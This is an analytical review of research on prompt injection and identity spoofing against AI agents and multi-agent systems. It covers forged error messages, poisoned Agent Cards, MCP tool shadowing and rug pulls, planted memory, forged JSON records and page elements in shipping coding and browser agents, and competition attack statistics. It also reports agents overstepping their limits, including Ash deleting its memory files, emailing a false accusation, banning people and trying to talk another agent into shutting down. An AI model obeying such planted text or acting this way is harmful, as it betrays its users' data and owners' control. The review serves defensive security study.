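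The researchers tested three frameworks for building multi-agent systems, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with models from the GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 families. In their main test, which used a malicious web page, they report average attack success rates of 45% to 64% across five set-ups. Where they also tried ordinary prompt injections, these succeeded in 0% to 1% of runs. In four of the five set-ups, the reported average is lower than the simple mean of the figures for the individual models. The simple means range from about 49% to 77%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but this discrepancy is much smaller than the difference from ordinary injection.

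The researchers also asked the systems openly to run malicious code. GPT-4o never did so and refused outright 72% of the time. The false error message succeeded against the same model in 58% to 90% of runs, depending on the set-up. As in the malware study, the tests differed in both the request and how it reached the model. The open request named a harmful action, while the error message presented running the file as the only way to read it. The results show that the disguise and the relay together can overcome a model's refusals, but not how much each contributes.

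The attacker forged the error message, but the agents that passed it on were genuine and honest. Checking each agent's identity would have correctly confirmed that the report came from the file-reading agent. One agent's refusal also did not protect the system in one AutoGen run. The coding agent refused to write malicious code, but the file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning against executing it, and a third agent executed it.

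### Tests from 2026

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, attacked a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 attack types, and for each type reported the highest success rate among GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. These rates averaged 19% for attacks through user input, 31% for messages between agents and 43% for tool outputs. The rate was 34% for agent messages that imitated the formatting of a system message, compared with 18% for user input that did the same.

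These figures fit the idea that models give extra weight to internal messages, but they can't confirm it, because the researchers used different texts for each channel and kept revising the ones that failed. Attacks through tool outputs also succeeded more often than attacks through peer messages, whereas in the malware study the peer route succeeded most often. The paper is from 2026 but its models are from 2024, so it doesn't show whether newer models have become more careful with their peers.

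Agents resisted more often in *An Exploration of Attacks on AI Agent Systems* (2026), where most attempts to make agents in a group chat reveal a secret failed. In one case an agent revealed it, but the other two agents didn't repeat it. When a root agent coordinated subagents, a single request succeeded in none of five trials and repeating it up to 15 times succeeded in three of five, though these are too few trials to establish a success rate.

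*The Troy Moment* (2026) placed groups of agents in a shared workspace and found that they typically re-verified a peer's claims before acting on them. This is compatible with the malware study, because an agent can check a claim about a broken file by opening the file but has no similar way to check whether it should run a command.

In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), one agent made unsafe requests of another, which complied more often when it had the lower status. An attacker might therefore gain more by posing as an orchestrator than as an equal. None of these studies repeats the malware test with the wording held constant, so the effect of a request coming from a peer agent, apart from its wording, remains unmeasured.

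### False labels on subagents

A false identity can also help an agent get work. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, built a benchmark called TrustFork in which an orchestrator chooses among four subagents. One has a hidden risky goal, such as following a malicious instruction in a skill file, and the other three serve the user. The orchestrator may see a label that gives each subagent's model, its capability tier, or whether it shares the orchestrator's model family. The researchers can make these labels false.

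The tests produced 27,826 valid runs from 16 combinations of an orchestrator model and an agent framework. The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The results below come from the eight models tested on OpenCode, one of the three frameworks.

| What happened | True family labels | Reversed family labels |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained the risky response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
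| The risky subagent received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
| Its response determined what the system did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

Reversing the labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response, but the share of tasks in which that response determined the action rose by only about seven percentage points. The last row is a better measure of the danger, since a bad recommendation does little harm unless it leads to action.

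Even those seven points may not come entirely from the labels. Each risk scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of seven ways to display identity, three goals for the risky subagent and three rules on how many subagents to consult, so no tasks are left to test every display with the same group of models. In the paper's example of reversed family labels, the truthful version uses a mixed group of models and the version with false labels uses four copies of one model, so the subagents' behaviour may have changed along with their labels.

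The orchestrators still acted on the risky response in 72% of cases where another subagent contradicted it, averaged over the 16 systems. Such contradictions were fairly rare. When orchestrators on OpenCode could decide how many subagents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response.

In TrustFork, the attacker uses a risky subagent that pursues a harmful goal and may also carry a forged identity label. Correcting the label would leave the harmful goal in place. In a trial with one orchestrator model, harm increased when Mao and colleagues certified the displayed identities as genuine.

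### Agent Cards and session smuggling

Agents from different organisations can find and work with each other through the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its address and a description of its abilities. As Semiconductor Engineering's *Agent Card Poisoning* explains, some systems put the text of these cards directly into the context of the model that assigns the work. An instruction hidden in a card can make the system send a user's private data to the attacker.

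According to *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025), A2A did not require agents to sign their cards end to end, so an attacker could tamper with a genuine agent's card. A signature would expose this forgery. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes an attacker who has taken over a genuine agent and writes a self-description that gets the agent chosen for every task, so all the sensitive traffic passes through it. A signature wouldn't prevent this, because it identifies who published the card but doesn't verify the agent's claims about itself. *We Have All the Cards* (2026) adds ways to hide instructions from automated checks, such as look-alike characters or large amounts of harmless text.

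In October 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attack it calls agent session smuggling, in which a malicious agent already working with a victim hides instructions among ordinary requests and responses. A2A lets agents remember recent exchanges so that they can hold a coherent conversation, and the attack exploits this memory. The malicious agent can spread its attack over several messages, each of which may look like a normal part of the job.

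The malicious agent in this attack is the one the victim meant to contact, so an identity check at the start of the session would pass. The missing safeguard is a limit on what that agent may ask for.

An attacker can also forge an identity from inside the system. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a compromised agent that puts a trusted peer's name or role in its output's metadata. The monitoring screen then shows the output as the peer's work, which deceives the people supervising the agents. Verifying the sender would remove the false name, but the compromised agent could still send harmful output under its own name.

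### Tool servers that redefine each other's tools

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), programs called servers supply an agent with tools. A user might connect one server for email and another for a calendar. The agent reads all the servers' tool descriptions in the same context, so text from one server can affect how it uses another's tools.

In its April 2025 *MCP Security Notification*, the security company Invariant Labs described attacks that exploit these descriptions. One of the company's sample programs offers a tool called "add", along with an instruction to leak sensitive files, including the user's private keys. Another uses tool shadowing, in which a malicious server's text changes how the agent uses a trusted server's email tool. Every email the agent sends then also leaks to the attacker, even though the attacker never tampers with the trusted server.

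Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) combined shadowing with a rug pull to attack an agent connected to a trusted WhatsApp server and an untrusted server. In a rug pull, a server offers a harmless tool and alters it after the user has approved it. The altered tool caused the agent to send the user's message history to the attacker. Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* notes that the stolen data left through WhatsApp itself. Encryption gave no protection because the agent could read the messages just as the user could.

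The user had connected the untrusted server as a separate service, so it could change what the agent did with the genuine WhatsApp server without posing as that server. Proof of each server's identity wouldn't stop this attack, because the untrusted server is itself malicious. The programmer Simon Willison warns of an attack closer to impersonation, in which a malicious server can override or intercept calls meant for a trusted one that shares the same agent. Verified identities would help against that if the software also used them to decide which server receives each call.

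A genuine tool can return forged text too. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes messages that contain fake records with another person's name in the sender field. The agent mistakes these for real records from the tool.

ToolJack, an attack demonstrated by the security company Preamble, requires a machine that the attacker has already compromised. An intruder with that access can do damage in many other ways, so the demonstration shows little about what an outsider could do. Preamble, like Invariant Labs, is also a vendor reporting its own tests. Such demonstrations show that an attack is possible but don't measure how often it would succeed.

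### Planted memory

A false entry in an agent's memory could be more useful to an attacker than a false message, because it can affect every later session that retrieves it. The poisoned-document test by Lupinacci and colleagues, which succeeded in 58% of pairings, closely resembles this attack. They put the malicious text in a knowledge base, in the same passage as ordinary content, so that the agent would retrieve both. In most successful cases, the user still received the expected answer and had no sign that anything was wrong.

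However, an agent might trust its memory more than a knowledge base, because its memory is supposed to contain its own notes rather than documents by other people. Wei and colleagues found that agents were more vulnerable to attacks through skill files in their own workspace than through web pages, though the attacks used in the two cases were different.

Chang and colleagues' invented seven-turn conversations resemble planted history more closely. On InjecAgent, they worked far better with forged role markers than as plain text. But the false history arrived in a tool result during the same session, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if an agent found it in its saved notes.

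An attacker can plant a forged note in a genuine memory store. If the attacker writes the note directly, the software could expose it by recording who wrote each entry. But an agent may also read a poisoned web page and save the attacker's claim in its own words. The record would then correctly name the agent as the entry's author, even though the claim is false.

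## Impersonation of people in live agents and shipping products

Most of the agents in the tests so far worked in simulated offices with invented colleagues. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that ran around the clock among real people. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to these agents and tried to break them. The agents ran on OpenClaw, the open-source assistant that Wei and colleagues also used. Each had its own virtual machine, with persistent file storage and a shell for running commands, as well as an email account and access to the chat service Discord.

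Each agent had an owner, who set it up and could change or withdraw its permissions. Everyone else who talked to it was a non-owner. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions, character and notes about its user in text files, which it includes in the model's context at every turn. The agents could edit these files, so anyone who persuaded an agent to rewrite them changed the instructions it would follow later.

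Strangers often didn't need to impersonate anyone to get an agent to comply. The agents Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Another agent, Ash, gave a list of 124 emails to a non-owner who had claimed that time was running out. Most of the emails had nothing to do with that person. A false identity helps an attacker only when the agent would refuse a stranger, so the most informative impersonation attacks are those tried after the agent has refused.

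### One display name in two channels

In the eighth case study, a researcher repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to cooperate further, and said that such requests should go to its owner, Chris. The researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and asked again in the same channel. Changing a display name does not change the account's permanent user ID. Ash noticed that the ID was the same and refused again.

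Still using the name "Chris", the researcher opened a new private channel with Ash. This time Ash mistook the researcher for its owner and began preparing a system shutdown when asked. It also followed the researcher's instruction to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of people. The researcher then gave Ash new instructions that changed its name and reassigned administrative access. The later web edition of *Agents of Chaos*, which links to the logs, describes the files as overwritten and lists a recovery session after the attack, so the damage doesn't seem to have been permanent.

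Ash's second refusal had depended on the conversation in the first channel, which contained the earlier requests, Ash's suspicions about them, and the requester's user ID. Ash could therefore tell that "Chris" was the person it had just turned away. The new channel started with an empty conversation, so Ash could no longer match the attacker's unchanged user ID to the earlier requests. It apparently had no record of the real Chris's ID either, since Shapira and colleagues propose adding the owner's ID to its standing instructions. Ash judged mainly by the display name and the tone of the conversation.

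The check in the first channel had worked by recognising the attacker, not the owner, so an impostor whom Ash had never dealt with might have passed it in either channel.

The same method worked again after the two weeks ended. A researcher posed as Chris, told Ash that a man called Haman Harasha was trying to harm him and all Jews, and asked Ash to spread the warning as widely as it could. Ash emailed its whole mailing list and tried to post the accusation on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but a temporary suspension happened to block the post. Within minutes, several people in the study asked about the message. The email did come from Ash, so the recipients had no forged name to detect.

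OpenClaw's own code also made the mistake of trusting a changeable name. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classified 470 security advisories filed against the software between January and April 2026. Of these, 119 concerned the parts that receive messages from 15 chat platforms. That count covers the whole message-receiving layer, including signature checks, and not only name-spoofing flaws. The recurring cause was that the code decided who had access by checking sender fields that users can change on the platform. Even a model that judges identity perfectly can't correct this, because the software admits the wrong person before the model reads anything.

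### A shared document with the standing of memory

In the tenth case study, a researcher gained influence over Ash without impersonating anyone. The researcher suggested that they write a "constitution" for the Discord server together. They kept the text in a GitHub Gist, an online document that the researcher could keep editing, and Ash saved the link in its memory file. From then on, whatever the researcher wrote in the document could reach Ash as part of its own rules.

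The researcher then added "holidays" on which agents should behave in particular ways. On one, the "Agents' Security Test Day", Ash was supposed to manipulate other agents into shutting down, and it sent Flux six emails trying to do this. The researcher also added a table of banned members with invented reasons. Ash enforced the bans by removing people from the server, including researchers in the study. When other agents asked about the constitution, Ash gave them the link without anyone telling it to.

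Checking the owner's ID would have stopped the false Chris but not this attack, because the memory file was genuine and Ash itself had saved the link. The text behind the link changed later, much as a tool server can change a tool after the user has approved it. To catch this, Ash would have had to remember who could edit the document and treat each new version as that person's words.

The editions of *Agents of Chaos* differ on how easily the attack worked. In the February paper, Ash "readily" complied once the researcher reminded it of the holiday. In the later web edition, Ash refused about half the time. After each refusal the researcher reworded the instruction, sometimes using the reasons Ash had given, and Ash eventually complied in every case. The later account is more useful because it shows that a refusal offered little protection against someone who could keep editing the document.

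### Impersonations that the agents refused

Several attempts to claim authority failed. In the twelfth case study, a researcher asked an agent to publish a fake system update containing encoded instructions to other agents. The researcher also tried an image with written commands, fake configuration commands that supposedly switched off safety filters, and fake administrator override tags. The agent refused more than 14 variations. It decoded the hidden instructions, recognised them as an attempt to steal data, and replied that "fake authority tags don't grant authority".

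That reply is encouraging, but the requests were plainly harmful. They included spreading a false warning that a server was about to lose its data and explaining how to hotwire a car. The agent would probably have refused its owner too, so the refusals don't show that it would ignore the same tags around an ordinary request.

The fifteenth case study was a better test of identity. A researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner, Andy, and said an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. The researcher asked both agents to ignore the "fake" Andy. Both recognised the attempt at manipulation and refused.

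The two agents reached the right answer by a weak method. To check whether Andy's Discord account had been stolen, they relied on a message from that account confirming that he was still their creator, which a thief would also have written. Each agent also treated the other's agreement as support, although both relied on the same account. When the researcher offered other evidence, such as a photograph or answers to personal questions, they rejected it because the sender controlled it. A real owner who had lost his accounts would have had no way to regain access.

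Doug and Mira, running on Claude Opus 4.6, refused the false Andy, while Ash, running on Kimi K2.5, accepted the false Chris. Claude Opus 4.6 may resist impostors better, but the difference in the attacks could also explain the results. The false Andy wrote from an unfamiliar address and contradicted an account that the agents already trusted, while the false Chris appeared in an empty channel where nothing contradicted him.

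### What a case study without a rate can establish

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that serious failures exist, not estimate how often their agents fail, so one counterexample is enough. The false Chris took control of at least one running agent using only a display name in a new channel. Owners of similar agents have good reason to check whether theirs could be taken over the same way.

The study doesn't show how often impersonating an owner works, because the team didn't record every failed attempt. Several researchers tried and failed before one succeeded. The agents' wide permissions also explain much of the damage. An agent that couldn't rewrite its own instructions might have accepted the false identity just as readily but suffered less damage.

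In the eighth case study, the same attacker used the same false name on the same agent, failing in one channel and then succeeding in another. This is stronger evidence than an isolated success, and it suggests that the attack worked because the second channel lacked the earlier conversation. But this is only one pair of attempts, so a proper test would repeat both versions many times with identical requests.

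### Untrusted data taken for trusted data

The false Chris changed a real name field, which Discord allowed. An attacker can also leave the real field alone and write a second, fake one into the body of a message. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, which Woohyuk Choi and colleagues released in July 2026, examines this method. They divide everything an agent retrieves into two parts:

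D = (D_T, D_U)

D_T is trusted data, which the tool or service supplies, and D_U is untrusted data, which an outsider can write. In an email, the sender's address and the message number belong to D_T, and the subject and body belong to D_U. The agent also has instructions, I, from its developer and user. The attacker adds text, D_A, to D_U. The sign ‖ below means that one piece of text contains or joins another.

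In the familiar kind of attack, which Choi and colleagues call instruction injection, the result is:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I ‖ D_A, (D_T, D_U))

In agent data injection, it is:

LLM(I, (D_T, D_U ‖ D_A)) ≈ LLM(I, (D_T ‖ D_A, D_U))

The left side is the same in both formulas because both attacks put the attacker's text in the untrusted part. The right side describes how the model behaves. In instruction injection, the model produces nearly the same output as if the attacker had written part of its instructions. In agent data injection, it produces nearly the same output as if the email service itself had supplied the attacker's text as a fact, such as a sender's name.

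The agent therefore still does what its user asked, but with false information. For example, if a user asks for a summary of what Alice wrote, the agent summarises a message that the attacker wrote and marked as Alice's. The planted text doesn't need to contain an instruction, although Choi and colleagues still class the attack as indirect prompt injection.

The instruction hierarchy does not help here, because the real sender field and the body of the email arrive in the same tool result. The email service's verification of the real sender does not help either if the model reads a forged sender field next to the real one.

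### Why a model accepts punctuation that a program rejects

Tools usually return records in a fixed format. JSON, for instance, uses characters called delimiters, with braces around each record and quotation marks around each field name and most values. The attacker writes an email whose body looks like the end of one record and the start of another from a different sender.

A well-made tool escapes the attacker's quotation marks by putting a backslash in front of each. A parser, the program that reads JSON by exact rules, then treats them as part of the body and finds one email with strange text. A language model instead infers where a field ends from how the text looks, so it may mistake a passage that closely resembles a new record for a real one. Choi and colleagues call the technique probabilistic delimiter injection because the fake punctuation doesn't have to work every time.

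Forged JSON records can succeed without the correct quotation marks. On OpenAI's GPT-5.2, forged records with escaped quotation marks succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 43.3% for curly quotation marks, 42.6% for single ones, and 38.8% for dollar signs in their place. The completeness of the record made a larger difference. Across six models, complete records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks, and loose fields that didn't form a valid record succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%. The models seem to respond more to the layout of the whole record than to any one character.

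The forged role markers in Chang and colleagues' experiments were more fragile, since look-alike letters removed nearly all their advantage. Those markers imitated one template. Data formats may be easier to imitate because a model has to read records from many tools, though neither study tested this explanation.

Exact punctuation mattered more on lists of web page elements. A forged button in the correct format worked on GPT-5.2 every time, while versions with the wrong brackets or dots worked between 20.0% and 53.3% of the time. An attacker can easily use the correct format, because the web agents the researchers examined don't escape these characters.

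### Success rates by data format

The researchers tested the six models on questions about retrieved data, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contains. The JSON records covered calendars, cloud files, emails, GitHub comments and issues, and paper reviews. An attack succeeded if the model's answer contained the attacker's data.

| Model | JSON records | Web page elements |
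|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The JSON rates all lie within 12 percentage points of each other. The web rates range from 33.3% to 100%, but all are multiples of one-fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model. In that case, the difference between 93.3% and 100%, for example, would be a single attack.

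Without an attack, the models correctly answered 81% to 85% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web questions. They could therefore read both formats well, particularly the web format, where the forgeries did the most damage.

These tests measure whether a model misreads a record, not whether an agent acts on it. Choi and colleagues also added 108 data injections to AgentDojo and ran them against a GPT-5.2 agent with no extra defences. The data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for 935 of the benchmark's existing instruction injections.

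The contrast overstates how safe the model is from injected instructions. Edelman and colleagues' forged conversations did far better on AgentDojo against GPT-5.4, a later model from the same company, so the existing attacks are probably weak by current standards. The goals also differ, since a data injection can count as successful when the agent gives a wrong final answer, while many of the existing attacks require it to carry out a separate task. The comparison still shows that a model can become very good at ignoring suspicious instructions and yet accept a false author field as true.

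### Forged records in shipping products

Choi and colleagues then demonstrated the method on products that people use. These included the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. They also included Anthropic's browser agent Claude in Chrome, the Google coding tool Antigravity, which can also browse, and the open-source web agent Nanobrowser.

| What the attacker forges | Products affected | What the agent does |
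|---|---|---|
| A maintainer's comment | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Runs the attacker's command on the user's computer |
| The record of a tool call | Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI | Merges code that it never examined |
| A page element | Claude in Chrome, Antigravity, Nanobrowser | Clicks a button of the attacker's choice |
| The sender of an email | ChatGPT, Claude | Names the wrong sender |
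| An administrator's Slack message | Claude Code connected to Slack | Attributes the attacker's words to the administrator |

The maintainer attack exploits a precaution that careful developers take. Because anyone can comment on a public GitHub project, they ask the agent to apply only the fix that a maintainer suggested for a known error. Given such a request, the agents normally ignore commands from strangers. The attacker therefore posts a comment containing a second, fake comment with another author's name and a maintainer label. The real author field still shows the attacker's account, but the agent reads the fake comment as a separate one and proposes to run the command in it.

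Wei et al.'s tests with familiar colleagues suggested that agents give a known name extra weight without being told to. Here the user has explicitly told the agent to do so, so once the agent misreads the record, it obeys the forged maintainer.

In the tool-record attack, an outsider proposes a malicious change to a project's code. In the description of the change, the outsider imitates a record of the agent's own work rather than a person. The fake record shows the agent fetching the new code and finding a harmless edit. When the user asks the agent to review the change and merge it if it looks good, the agent reads the description, concludes that it has already seen the code, and moves to merge it.

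The page-element attack exploits how browser agents handle web pages. The software gives the model a short numbered list of the page's buttons and texts, and keeps a private map from those numbers to the real elements. An attacker writes a product review that looks like another entry in the list, a "Read More" button with the number of the real "Buy Now" button. When the model tries to click "Read More" to see all the reviews, the software clicks "Buy Now" instead. The numbers run in sequence, so the attacker can work out the right one in advance. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas browser, which gives page elements random identifiers.

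On ChatGPT and Claude, the researchers only showed that the assistant would name a false sender when a user asked who wrote an email. This is a weaker result than command execution, but a user might act on the answer. In the Slack version, any ordinary workspace member could make the summary attribute sensitive statements to the administrator.

The attacker has to know how each product formats its data. For tools that run on the user's computer, an attacker can install a copy and inspect it. Formats that exist only on a company's servers are harder to learn, and the researchers extracted them by prompting the models to reveal them. Choi told The Hacker News that this worked on GPT, Claude and Gemini with varying effort, and that a company's small and large models tend to share a format, so an attacker can extract it from whichever model reveals it more easily.

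Another attack on Anthropic's browser extension fakes a user's click rather than text. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes research by Manifold Security on nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. Another extension in the same browser can fake the click, because Anthropic's extension doesn't check that a person made it. The fake click can make Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker first has to get a malicious extension into the browser, so this is a narrower threat than a planted review. Manifold rates it high severity, or critical if the user has allowed Claude to act without asking.

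### User approvals and the vendors' responses

Most of the serious demonstrations, including those that ran an attacker's code or bought a product, work only if the user approves the step or has turned off approval prompts. By default, all three coding agents require the user's approval before they run a command, including the command that merges code, and Claude in Chrome requires it before clicking.

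The prompts gave the user little information. Claude in Chrome's message named the website but not the element the agent was about to click. Claude Code described the attacker's command as one that the maintainer had suggested, because the model that wrote the description had already misread the comment. A user who trusts that explanation is checking the command against an account based on the forged comment, much as Doug and Mira checked Andy's account by asking the account itself. A developer who looked at the proposed code on GitHub would notice the difference, but would also be doing the review that the agent was supposed to do.

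Choi and colleagues didn't measure how often users approve these prompts, and they give no success rates for the products. The demonstrations show that the attacks can work on the named tools, but the percentages come from models and a simulated agent.

The researchers informed the vendors before publication. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser hadn't replied when the paper came out. Choi later told The Hacker News that the three companies had confirmed the attack as valid, but that his team had heard of no fix, "whether shipped or planned". The Hacker News found no public report of anyone using the attack outside research. Google has since deprecated Gemini CLI instead of patching it, according to Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026), a September article about a different flaw. People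 who still use Gemini CLI are therefore unlikely to get a fix for the forged comments either.

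## How often impersonation appears in collected attacks and reported incidents

An attack that works in a demonstration may still be rare in practice, because attackers may not know about it or may find that simpler attacks work well enough. Evidence of how often impersonation occurs can be found in large collections of attack text, reports of disclosed flaws, and public web pages where someone has planted instructions.

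### Twenty datasets in one collection

Damianakis and Psounis merged twenty public datasets, released between 2022 and 2026, to test their PIAtlas taxonomy. Nearly half of the 868,374 records were exact duplicates. Removing them left 444,498 distinct attack instructions. About 94% of these came from public competitions, and some competition entries aren't attacks.

They labelled only 8,663 of the records. Of these, 4,663 are templates from thirteen benchmarks, and 4,000 are a random sample of templates from the LLMail-Inject competition. A template is the reusable wording of an attack, with a placeholder for the attacker's particular request.

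Claude Opus 5.5 labelled the templates, listing every technique in each one and quoting the words that showed it. Damianakis then labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed 98.7% of the time on whether a template imitated the format of a trusted source. They chose exactly the same set of detailed techniques for only 56% of the templates, so the broad classes are more reliable than the finer labels. Damianakis was the only human checker and also helped design the taxonomy, so the test doesn't show whether other experts would apply it the same way.

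### What the labels count as imitation

The PIAtlas class closest to role spoofing, "structural spoofing", covers text whose format imitates a trusted part of the conversation, such as a fake role label, an invented earlier turn or a counterfeit tool result. It also includes tags that present a message as an important notice, even if they name no source. A template in which the attacker simply claims to be the user's boss goes into a different class, "social engineering", together with flattery, false deadlines and invented business reasons. Neither class measures identity spoofing exactly.

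| Source | Templates | Structural spoofing | Social engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40% | 0% |
| BrowseSafe | 1,079 | 33% | 82% |
| PIArena | 495 | 42% | 40% |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20% | 0% |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94% | 89% |
| All thirteen benchmarks | 4,663 | 35.3% | 29.5% |
| LLMail-Inject sample | 4,000 | 75.6% | 66.6% |

In the benchmarks, 428 templates, or about 9%, belong to both classes. About 56% belong to at least one, so at most that share could involve identity spoofing. The true share must be lower, because many social engineering templates make no claim about who is speaking.

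Structural spoofing nearly always appears together with a third class, "instruction manipulation". This overlap means little, because that class includes plain commands, which almost every injection contains.

The overall figure of 35.3% also depends on how the benchmarks' designers built their templates. Agent Security Bench combines 400 tool names with five wordings, two of which contain structural spoofing, so its share is 40%. Those two wordings, repeated 400 times each, supply nearly half of the structural spoofing in the benchmark group. Without this benchmark, the overall figure would be about 32%, so the repetition barely changes the average, but the group contains far fewer distinct forgeries than spoofing templates.

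AgentDojo's 94% has a similar explanation. Its best-known attack uses a greeting written in the user's name, inside a tag that marks the text as an important message. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests, including the name added little to the attack's success. A benchmark can include impersonation in almost every template and still test only a weak form of it.

### What competitors tried against live defences

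*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) released data from a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The assistant had several defences, including injection classifiers and a second model used as a judge. Contestants could revise an attack after it failed, whereas a benchmark's templates are fixed.

Structural spoofing and social engineering were each more than twice as common in this sample as in the benchmarks. This was true of social engineering even after Damianakis and Psounis used the human labels to correct its share from 66.6% to 59.3%. The two shares are so large that at least about a third of the sample must combine both techniques, compared with 9% of the benchmark templates. Obfuscation, which hides the meaning of an instruction from filters, appeared in 69% of the sample, compared with 5% in the benchmarks.

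Damianakis and Psounis conclude that attackers who face a live defence rely much more on forging the source and hiding the request. That makes sense, since a filter trained to spot blunt commands is more likely to miss disguised ones. But the evidence comes from one competition in one setting, and contestants may have copied popular formats from each other. The sample also over-represents attacks that got the assistant to send an email, because of how the organisers released the labelled data.

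### Why these shares don't measure risk

Only 2,027 of the 148,514 distinct LLMail-Inject submissions, or 1.4%, achieved their objective. The 75.6% that imitated a trusted format were therefore mostly failed attempts, and the successful submissions could easily all be among the other 24.4%. Damianakis and Psounis don't compare the success rates of submissions with and without this structural spoofing, so we can't tell from these shares whether it helped.

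The 1.4% doesn't measure risk either, because contestants could easily try many times and a real attacker may need only one success. The benchmark shares are even less representative of real attacks, because they reflect what researchers chose to write. If Agent Security Bench had used a plain command in place of one of its two forged wordings, its share of forged wordings would have dropped from 40% to 20%.

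A collection of attack texts is not enough to estimate risk, because it doesn't show how often attackers send forged text to working agents, how often those agents obey, or how much damage follows.

### Thirteen disclosed attacks on products

Damianakis and Psounis also classified thirteen attacks on named products that researchers and security companies disclosed between August 2024 and April 2026. They call these attacks incidents, but they credit all thirteen to the people who found and reported the flaw, so the list records demonstrations rather than attacks on actual victims.

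Five of the attacks used structural spoofing:

| Product and date | Who disclosed it | What the attack text did |
|---|---|---|
| Slack AI, August 2024 | PromptArmor | Imitated a system error with a link for logging in again |
| ChatGPT Atlas, October 2025 | NeuralTrust | Imitated a web address, which the browser then treated as the user's prompt |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | HiddenLayer | Imitated the end of a tool result, a user message and the agent's own reasoning |
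| claude.ai, March 2026 | Oasis Security | Put a request inside HTML tags in a pre-filled chat message |
| Three coding agents, April 2026 | Guan and colleagues | Imitated the end of a quoted title and the start of a trusted section |

A sixth attack, on Anthropic's Claude and Cowork, used it only in one variant, which disguised a document as a skill file.

The OpenClaw attack most resembles the forged conversations that researchers have tested in laboratories. A web page contained copies of the agent's own control sequences and a request to run a shell command. The resulting script planted instructions that persisted after the agent left the page.

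In the attacks on Atlas and claude.ai, the attacker's text actually reached the model through the user's channel, so even a model that tracked roles perfectly would have read it as the user's. Atlas failed to recognise the malformed address and passed it to the model as the user's own prompt. On claude.ai, a link put hidden text into the chat box, which the user then sent along with the visible message.

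None of the thirteen classifications includes a written claim of authority, such as a claim to be the user's manager. Two attacks count as social engineering, but both gave a false purpose for the request, not a false identity. PIAtlas classifies only the attack text and treats delivery separately, so a false account name could have gone uncounted. Still, sender spoofing doesn't appear to have been the main method in any of the attacks.

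Several attacks succeeded without disguising their source. One demonstration against Atlas used fully visible text on a web page, addressed to ChatGPT by name, with instructions on where to navigate. Researchers who only want to prove that a flaw exists have no reason to forge a source if a plain instruction works. Thirteen published cases, chosen partly for their impact, can't establish how common any technique is.

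### Whether EchoLeak involved impersonation

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is probably the best-known of the thirteen. Aim Security found that an outsider could steal a company's data by emailing someone who used Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot retrieved the email automatically and followed the instructions in it to collect other information the user could see, then put that information into the address of an image in its reply. Loading the image sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

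The email presented its instructions as routine steps for its human recipient and did not mention AI. This got it past an injection classifier. It also asked that nobody mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons. Damianakis and Psounis classify this as a false pretext and find neither structural spoofing nor a claim of authority in the text.

On this evidence, EchoLeak was an attack through untrusted content, not identity spoofing. The email hid whom its instructions were for, but the attack as described didn't require a false sender name. The attacker may still have used one, since the classification doesn't cover the sender line. Verifying the sender's address wouldn't have stopped an attacker who used their own account.

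The subtitle of the case study *EchoLeak* (2025) calls the attack the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. The attack targeted a real product, but Microsoft reported no known exploitation against customers, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. These scores reflect how much damage an attacker could do and how easily, but they don't measure how often the flaw was exploited.

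### Injections on public web pages

In 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections that people had planted on websites. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, including blogs and forums but little social media. They first looked for phrases typical of injections, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. They then used Gemini to classify the purpose of each suspicious passage, and people reviewed the results. The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches came from articles and papers about prompt injection.

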